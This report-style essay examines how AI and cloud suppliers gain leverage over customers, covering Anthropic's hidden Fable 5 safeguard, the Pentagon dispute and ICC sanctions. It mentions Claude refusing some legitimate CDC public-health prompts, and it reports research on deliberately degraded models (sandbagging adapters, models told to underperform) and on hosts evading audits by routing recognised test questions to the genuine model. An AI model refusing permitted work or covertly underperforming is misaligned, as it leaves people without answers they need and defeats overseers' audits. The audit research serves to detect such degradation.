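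The hardest objection to answer came from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that if the aim was to slow the frontier down, the company with the top model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the rule slowed everyone except the leader. Anthropic's position is not quite inconsistent, because it said it feared developers with weaker safeguards than its own. But it requires everyone else to accept Anthropic's judgement of whose safeguards are good enough.

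Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to Anthropic than most of the critics were. He thought a company may legitimately stop others from using its product to build rivals, and he pointed out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see. But he considered the secrecy a serious mistake. If 0.03% of requests are affected but users worry about 3% of them, they start to suspect sabotage in every odd answer about machine learning. He thought visibly switching to Opus 4.8 in ten times as many cases would have done less damage.

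Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and software using the API would get a refusal with a reason. The restriction itself remained. Anthropic also warned that customers might see more false alarms, which is consistent with its earlier argument for keeping the safeguard hidden.

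Even the visible fallback was easy to miss. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers struggled to work out which model had answered their questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. In some subjects, how they treated blocked questions greatly affected the scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 could answer the blocked questions, and 56% when the testers counted each refusal as a failure.

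### How many tests it takes to notice

Suppose a customer suspects that a model which used to complete 80% of its tasks now completes 75%. AI models succeed on some attempts and fail on others for no obvious reason, so a few bad days prove nothing. The customer could compare two groups of tasks, one run on the normal model and one on the suspect service. The number needed in each group is approximately

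$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real drop of this size (its statistical *power*). With success rates of 0.80 and 0.75, the answer is about 1,090 tasks in each group. A drop to 60% would be much easier to catch, with about 80 tasks in each. Running the same tasks both times can also help, because some of the variation in difficulty then cancels out.

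That calculation assumes that every test task triggers the throttle. If only one task in ten does, the average drop is half a percentage point instead of five, and the customer needs about 101,000 tasks in each group. If the tasks are a random sample of ordinary traffic and 0.03% of them trigger it, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, the customer needs about 11 billion in each group. So the customer has to guess which subject the provider is throttling and test tasks on that subject.

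A test for weakened service also needs a baseline. Earlier scores work if the provider weakened the model after release, but Fable 5 had its hidden safeguard from the first day, so there were no earlier scores without it. Sending the same tasks from a second, anonymous account could expose a throttle aimed at particular customers, but not one triggered by the content of the request, which was the kind Anthropic described.

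### Research on auditing hosted models

Most research on this problem concerns a more ordinary kind of cheating, in which a company that hosts a model quietly replaces it with a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the available detection methods and found that most failed against subtle changes. Software they trained to distinguish a model's writing from that of its compressed version, which is cheaper to run, did no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself revealed little more than which family it belonged to. A statistical comparison of answers could catch some full replacements of large models, but the host could avoid detection by using the substitute for only a fifth of the answers.

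Later tests are better. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising a batch of answers would be if they came from the advertised model. When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations tried. On 26 services that used the advertised model, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time.

Detecting that a model has changed is easier than identifying what changed, and it can be very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) presents a method that can detect a single step of extra training from one-word exchanges, using the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. However, only 23% of the services it could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, supplied those probabilities.

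In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a way to detect changes to a model from the words it returns. They set the model to always choose the most likely next word, then searched for short prompts on which two words were tied. The model alternates between the two words on these prompts, but even a tiny change to it tends to break the tie, so that it returns the same word every time. The researchers watched 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One host, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected users of one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

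A monitor like this would probably have missed Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because the monitor's prompts are only a single word or fragment long and none would look like a request for help with a pretraining pipeline. The cheap methods can detect a change that a provider makes to the model for all users, but a targeted throttle affects very few of them.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that a host that can recognise an audit's test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. New questions help only until the host learns what a test looks like. Their own method needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Auditors can get one for open-weight models, which many companies host, but only Anthropic can supply one for Fable 5. A test based on answers alone also can't prove that a change was deliberate. Chauvin and colleagues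 note that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

Perhaps a deliberately weakened model would give itself away by making strange mistakes. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, tried to lower a small open model's scores to chosen levels. They did it with an adapter, a product of the parameter-efficient fine-tuning that Anthropic had listed, and on reasoning questions they came within 1.9 points of their targets. At the most extreme setting, up to 97% of the new errors on multiple-choice questions fell on the same letter, which no naturally weak model in their study did. But that clue disappears if the person weakening the model knows to correct for it, and when the model had to operate software tools its errors looked much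 more natural. (Simply asking a model to do worse was hopeless. Claude Opus 5, told to perform at 60% of its ability, scored 98%. Told to perform at 40%, it scored 22%.)

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test works reliably against a determined provider. They see more promise in hardware that certifies exactly which program and model it ran. In their trial, this slowed output by less than 3% under heavy load. However, the provider has to offer the certificates, and a throttle written into the certified program would go undetected unless outsiders could also inspect the program.

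### Windsurf and its would-be owner

Open withdrawals are much easier to study. Windsurf sold a code editor that let programmers choose between models from several companies. In spring 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic then released its Claude 4 models in May without giving Windsurf direct access to them. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was also cutting nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for the older Claude 3 models. He said Windsurf had received less than five days' notice and had been willing to pay for full capacity.

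Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a few days later that it would be "odd" for the company to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers it expected to keep. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic also had a competitive interest because its Claude Code competed with Windsurf's editor.

Windsurf partly replaced the lost access by buying Claude capacity from other companies that hosted the models, and it offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users with their own Anthropic accounts could still connect Claude, but those on free plans lost the built-in version. Windsurf did not publish an estimate of the customers or revenue it lost as a result. The visible loss was several weeks without normal access to the newest Claude models, in a market where programmers change tools easily.

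OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July. Press accounts blamed a disagreement over whether Microsoft would get rights to Windsurf's technology, not the loss of Claude. Google hired Mohan and some of the staff, and Cognition, another maker of AI programming tools, bought the rest of the company. Cognition promptly announced that Windsurf had full access to the latest Claude models again. Cognition's coding agent also competes with Claude Code, so Anthropic had apparently restricted Windsurf's access because OpenAI might buy it, not merely because it was a competitor.

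Anthropic did not publicly demand that Windsurf refuse OpenAI's offer, and there is no sign that it did so privately. But any young company that resells several firms' models now has reason to ask what it would lose by selling itself to one of them. If Claude is valuable to its users, losing access to it is a real disadvantage of moving to a rival, whether or not anyone intended a threat.

### OpenAI loses its access to Claude

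At the end of July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. The magazine Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on programming, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Neither company described any notice period.

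OpenAI replied that testing rival systems was standard in the industry. It said it respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which would have let OpenAI continue the testing it had publicly defended. OpenAI also had capable coding models of its own, and it released GPT-5 about a week later. Few customers of an AI company would lose so little from a cutoff, so the case can't show much about how a dependent firm behaves.

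### Customers with Chinese owners

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China. In September 2025 it extended the rule, effective immediately, to companies anywhere that were more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported region such as China. A subsidiary in Singapore could lose access to Claude because of who owned it, even if it had broken no law and had not misused Claude.

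Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to advance military projects or train competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This is one of the few public figures for how much revenue a model company will give up to exclude customers. The loss also fits Wagner's point that suppliers usually have to give up money to pursue a political aim.

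Zhipu, one of the larger Chinese model companies, offered departing Claude users free usage and help moving their software to its own model. ByteDance's programming tool Trae kept Claude until November and then continued with models from other companies. No one has measured how much quality or time the affected firms lost.

Some customers kept out by regional restrictions, payment barriers or high prices turn to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three of these services with the official versions and found widespread differences in behaviour. Some appeared to be supplying a different model from the one they advertised. A customer who uses a shadow API to get around an open cut-off may therefore risk secret degradation by a supplier with no reputation to protect.

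### Contract terms against competition

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to "build a competing product or service", including training competing AI models. OpenAI and Google have similar restrictions on developing competing models. Anthropic told Fortune that its ban was standard across the industry.

Read narrowly, a contract term that restricts competitors applies to a handful of laboratories. But model companies keep adding products, so a customer that sells programming or research software may become a competitor without changing anything, because its supplier has started selling the same thing. The supplier can usually close the account first and leave the customer to argue about the contract afterwards.

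These terms can also block one way for a customer to become less dependent. A firm that uses a hosted model heavily has thousands of good answers on file, and could use them to train a smaller model that it runs itself. It would then pay the supplier less, and losing access would be less disruptive. But if the supplier interprets this training as "competing", it may have grounds to cut the firm off.

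### What restrained Anthropic

These cases give little direct evidence that customers are afraid to challenge a supplier. Windsurf complained publicly within days, OpenAI defended its conduct, and researchers who used Claude for their work denounced Anthropic by name. But Windsurf and OpenAI spoke up after they had already lost access, when they had little to gain from silence. These cases would not include a firm that dropped a plan to build a competing product, or turned down a buyer, because it feared losing its model. Nobody has surveyed companies to find out how many have done so.

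Competition between providers limited the damage more than it prevented it. Windsurf could offer Gemini, Trae had other models, and OpenAI had its own. A customer in a market with one good model would have been much worse off. But competition also motivated most of these restrictions. Hospitals and insurers have less to fear from this motive than software companies do, because Anthropic gains nothing by weakening a hospital or an insurer.

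Concern for its reputation seems to have limited the secrecy of Anthropic's restrictions more than the restrictions themselves. No outcry made the company restore OpenAI's general access or drop the ownership rule, and Windsurf got Claude back only after its prospective owner changed. The hidden safeguard did cause an outcry and lasted less than two days, since every customer could wonder whether it was among the 0.03%. The public knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic had described it in the system card, and the tests available to customers would probably not have revealed it.

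## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over control of a military supplier

The US military had built Claude into classified systems, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses of the model. In early 2026 officials began to argue that they couldn't rely on such a company in a war. The Pentagon then removed Anthropic as a supplier, which took about seven months. It could do this because it had three other model companies under contract. The Pentagon could also punish Anthropic because it is part of the government of the company's home country.

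### How Claude got into military systems

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access, through other companies' platforms, to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. A partnership with the data company Palantir put Claude on classified networks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It made similar awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

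By early 2026 the military was using Claude in combat operations. eWeek reports that special forces used it in the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Palantir had also built it into Maven, a system the military used for targeting in the conflict with Iran.

Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for these customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets on its own. For a long time nobody at the Pentagon treated those two bans as a security problem. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after eighteen months of vetting, while the bans were in force.

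### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons. He objected to surveillance because he thought AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law doesn't protect people very much.

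Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin noted in the order, these threats contradict each other, since using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security.

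Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed designations of the company as a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers.

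The talks continued regardless. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote the memo that justified the designation, but two days later he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could do to the model

In a four-page memo, Michael described Claude as a "black box" controlled by a hostile company that might disable or alter the model during a military operation if the company thought its red lines had been crossed. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. This complaint went back to a December meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic had said that the Pentagon could call in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. The complaint has some force, because no commander wants to have to call a software company in the middle of a battle.

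Anthropic replied that it had no such switch. Once the military installs a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving it. The two bans were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government offered no evidence against this account and stopped defending the claim about mid-operation interference. By the summer it was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" future version, with hidden flaws that testing would miss.

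The new argument is harder to dismiss, because Fable 5's hidden safeguard weakened the model in a way that customers' own tests would probably have missed. The Pentagon reduces this risk by testing each model on the kinds of task it has in mind, but it can't test everything. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing it with a model from OpenAI or Google therefore doesn't solve the technical problem, and the government's case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

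Open refusals are a more ordinary risk. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice. But even a well-meant refusal can still leave someone without an answer they urgently need.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, and on the 26th Lin blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations while the case went on. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The second designation rested on a law that sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April that court declined to suspend it, reasoning that a pause would make the military prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier during a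 war. (eWeek's timeline has the appeals court overturning Lin's order, which it did not do.)

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. They had also not seriously considered milder measures, although the law required it. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. The statute at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had refused a contract term openly.

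The appeals court reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

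Lin had examined what seems to be the same dispute and found very little substance in it. In a conversation with a software vendor, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude. The government identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

The difference in wording explains only part of the disagreement between the courts, which also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Lin thought officials would have handled a quiet refusal differently. The timing supports her, since talk of a supply-chain risk began only after the argument reached the newspapers. But Anthropic refused and made its public statement on the same day, so it is hard to tell which Hegseth was punishing.

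Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could decline to buy it without making a declaration that damaged the company's reputation (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. Contractors have reason to worry, because other companies also train their models to refuse some requests.

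On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

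### Seven months to replace one model

Civilian agencies removed Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. An agency whose staff mainly use a model as an office assistant can switch it off in an afternoon, although its staff may then have to work without one.

The military needed much longer. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, or by about the start of September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. In a July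 memo, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove everything from Anthropic by 1 September (TechNews, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*, 2026).

The Pentagon missed its 180-day deadline to stop using Anthropic's products. On 11 September, officials expected to have all classified work off Claude by October and described early deployments of models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of that report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems and puts it at about two months, though it was closer to five weeks counting from the 180-day limit. Google, xAI and OpenAI took over the work, and military use of OpenAI's tools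 in particular had grown.

The Pentagon took seven months to move off Anthropic's models, even with an enormous budget, a presidential order and three alternatives already under contract. Most organisations have none of those advantages, though most also have fewer systems to rebuild and no classified networks. Nobody has published what the move cost or whether the new models work as well.

Seven months is also the time for a planned migration, with the old model still running. Anthropic couldn't shut down the installed copies, so the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements. If Anthropic cut off a company that uses Claude through an ordinary API, the company would have to do the same rebuilding without access to the old model.

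### What Anthropic lost and gained

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Contractors also had to work out whether they could still use Claude elsewhere in their businesses. The Justice Department eventually told the court that they could, even as a general tool for writing military software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

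Lin blocked most of the measures within a month, so the forecast was never properly tested. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring proved it had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force by then. Still, the dispute didn't deter investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to eWeek.

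Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best models. In April, a few weeks after the designation, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use the new Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with Amodei.

### Who had leverage over whom

Anthropic had less leverage than Hegseth's complaint about a "veto" implied. It asked the Pentagon to accept two restrictions, and the Pentagon chose to rebuild its systems instead. But Anthropic wasn't really trying to exploit the Pentagon's dependence. It never threatened to cut the military off, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work elsewhere. A company that threatened to withhold its next model in wartime might frighten a government much more, though the government could end that threat by seizing what it needed.

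The Pentagon's leverage also failed to make Anthropic drop its bans, though the company accepted the risk of losing billions of dollars by keeping them. One reason may be that giving in wouldn't have made Anthropic safe, which weakened the case for complying. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, and Lin concluded that signing on 27 February would not have spared it. But Amodei couldn't have known about that argument in February, and Michael's email suggests that a deal was close.

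The US government could also put more pressure on Anthropic than a hospital or a small country, which can only stop buying from it. The government could try to drive away the company's other customers, and it threatened to compel supply by law. Trump also promised "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out, which shows how much the military still needed its cooperation. In June the government used an export order to take two of the company's models offline.

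A provider's home government can therefore target it, and could use the Defense Production Act to make it serve the government's aims. This should worry foreign customers, because Anthropic's willingness to refuse its own government protects them less if the government can override the refusal.

Lin inferred that officials also meant the punishment as a warning to other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break, although it may have done so only because it wanted the business.

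### The case for a private veto

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, argues against Anthropic on democratic grounds, since voters can remove a president but did not elect Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. He accepts that such a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but says the armed forces have to know that what they bought will work.

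On the other side is the worry of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. The company that supplies the model may then be one of the last outsiders whose agreement the state needs. Amodei made a related case in January, when he called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic's supporters in court included civil-liberties groups, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. (One can of course oppose the punishment without wanting companies to have a veto.)

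Anthropic's refusal was a weak practical check because the company couldn't see whether the military was obeying the bans and couldn't enforce them if it wasn't. Hegseth had also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Competition protects a customer from an overbearing supplier, but it also lets a government find a supplier that won't object. A veto would hold only if every leading company kept to the same limits, and in that case a handful of executives would be setting military policy. Congress could write the two bans into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

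## Cloud and office services withdrawn under sanctions or company rules

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The United States isn't a member, and it objects to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. Since February 2025 it has used sanctions to cut off the court's officials, and later the court itself, from American companies. Unlike the customers who lost Fable 5, who had nothing to concede, the court could in principle make the specific concession the United States wants. The sanctions have made life hard for individual judges and driven away some of the court's partners, but they haven't made the court withdraw its arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister.

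### The prosecutor's email

President Trump authorised the sanctions after judges at the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The first target was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May 2025, court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Khan had also lost access to his bank accounts in Britain.

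Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. This contradicts the staff's account less than it seems to, because Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* describes Microsoft as staying in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's email account and leaving everyone else's services running.

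It is less clear who disconnected him. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told a committee of British MPs that the court had made that decision, "not Microsoft". The company later asked Parliament to correct his evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. But even if the court disconnected him, it did so because of the sanctions. An American company can't lawfully serve a person on the sanctions list without a licence, and the court presumably didn't want to risk losing its other Microsoft services over one account.

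Milward also tried to calm the MPs' wider fears. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he says that the infrastructure Microsoft builds in Britain "is not on wheels". That is true, but the location of the machines made no difference in Khan's case, as it made none with Fable 5.

### What the judges lost

The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, on 20 August 2025 over the Netanyahu warrant. Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. Expedia cancelled his reservation at a hotel in France twelve hours after he made it. In EenVandaag's *Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door* (2026), Guillou compared the experience to living in the 1990s again and called it unreal to share a list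 with members of al-Qaeda.

His Canadian colleague Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards and her Amazon and Google accounts, according to The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026). In June 2026 she and two other judges, from Uganda and Benin, sued Trump and other officials in New York, arguing that the sanctions were unlawful (AFP, *ICC judges sue Trump over 'draconian' sanctions*, 2026).

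The judges depended heavily on these companies. A person can shop without Amazon, but most European bank cards run on Visa or Mastercard, and those networks are much harder to replace. Someone who loses one card can use another, and someone whose email account is closed can normally buy a new one with a card, but Guillou lost several of these substitutes at once.

### Why firms stop more than the law requires

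Some of this damage came from companies that American law didn't directly bind. A French bank with ties to the United States also closed Guillou's accounts, according to Telegrafi's *Trump has targeted the former judge of the Special Court*. Verfassungsblog (2025) calls this *overcompliance*, where a European bank drops a sanctioned customer because it fears for its American business, even though the sanctions don't directly apply to it.

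Suppose the bank earns €200 a year from a judge's account and sees a one-in-a-million chance that keeping it will bring a €1 billion American penalty. The expected penalty is €1,000, which is more than the account earns, so the bank closes it. These numbers are invented, but real penalties can be that large. In 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling transactions that breached American sanctions. Paying lawyers to establish that one customer is safe may also cost more than the bank would make from them.

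Trump's order allows the United States to sanction anyone who gives a sanctioned person goods, services or technological support, even a firm with no American business. That firm could then lose access to its own bank and software. This risk also affects the kind of local supplier that critics of American technology recommend. ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of sanctions, according to CNews's *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026).

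Firms may also act faster than they have to. When the United States sanctioned Guillou, its sanctions office, OFAC, issued a licence giving companies until 19 September to wind down their dealings with the newly listed people, but Guillou says providers closed his accounts at once. For a company with millions of customers, checking the list automatically costs less than handling one customer separately for a month.

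The effect on human rights groups probably hurt the court more. Such groups are often first at the scene of a crime, and they pass on tips and help to find witnesses. Reporters contacted a hundred of them for Investico's *Organisaties die opkomen voor mensenrechten stoppen met leveren bewijsmateriaal*, and at least twenty had stopped or sharply reduced their work with the court. Human Rights Watch was one that stopped. Several said their American funders had forbidden the cooperation in new contracts. A German group not directly bound by American law said it couldn't risk being sanctioned, because that would endanger all its other work.

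The twenty may be a small part of the total, since many groups wouldn't speak on the record. They also show that the pressure affects work outside the sanctions' main stated purpose. Trump said the sanctions were mainly meant to protect Netanyahu, but one American donor barred a European group from using its money to help the court at all, and that group's investigations also covered East Africa and Ukraine.

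The EU's "blocking statute" offers a partial remedy, because it can forbid European companies to comply with listed foreign sanctions. The EU had not applied it to the court's case by early November 2026. It might not have helped much, because a company can usually find another reason to drop a customer. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company in this position may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the American sanctions, it must prove otherwise. Judges must also consider whether forcing the company to continue would cost it too much, and Telekom Deutschland's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

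Overcompliance gives the home state more leverage than its law does. American officials didn't have to order ProcoliX or the German group to do anything. Overcompliance also makes the damage harder to reverse, because a nervous supplier isn't obliged to return when a sanction is lifted.

### The move to openDesk

In response, the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, which provides word processing, email and other office tools, Handelsblatt reported on 30 October 2025. openDesk combines at least nine open-source products, according to The Stack. ZenDiS, a company wholly owned by the German state, maintains it (Brussels Signal, *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office 'to remain autonomous'*, 2025). The migration was to cover about 1,800 workstations (Open Source For You, *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open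 Source openDesk Platform*, 2025).

By 25 September 2026 the court was using openDesk instead of Microsoft's software, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which was based on a Financial Times report. The court is an organisation of modest size, and the move took at most eleven months from the first news of it. The court could keep using the old system in the meantime, as the Pentagon could while replacing Claude. It had also decided to give up every information system owned by companies under American jurisdiction, according to CNews's *Больше никакой Америки* (2026). That is a much bigger job than replacing office software, and no public account gives its cost or the court's progress.

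ZenDiS should be harder to intimidate than ProcoliX because it is state-owned, so sanctioning it would mean sanctioning part of the German government's administration. openDesk is also open source, so the court could keep running its copy without ZenDiS if it had the machines and staff.

The court also had problems besides software. Deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan, herself under sanctions, said the court had spent the year building a "buffer" that included emergency arrangements for health insurance and banking. The court had paid its staff months in advance in case it could no longer run its payroll.

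### Sanctions on the whole court

By then the United States had sanctioned thirteen current or former officials. They included the court's president, Tomoko Akane, who was added in August 2026 (OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation*, 2026). On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court as an institution. Quell (2026), in *'Piece by piece'*, reported that the measures cut the court off from American technology companies and financial services, and even from using dollars. American companies got six months to end their business with the court.

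This time the demand was public. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ..." (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The demand is compellence, and the six months give the court time to comply. Rubio also said he expected allies to join in, but eight of them, including Japan, France and Britain, issued a joint statement opposing the sanctions.

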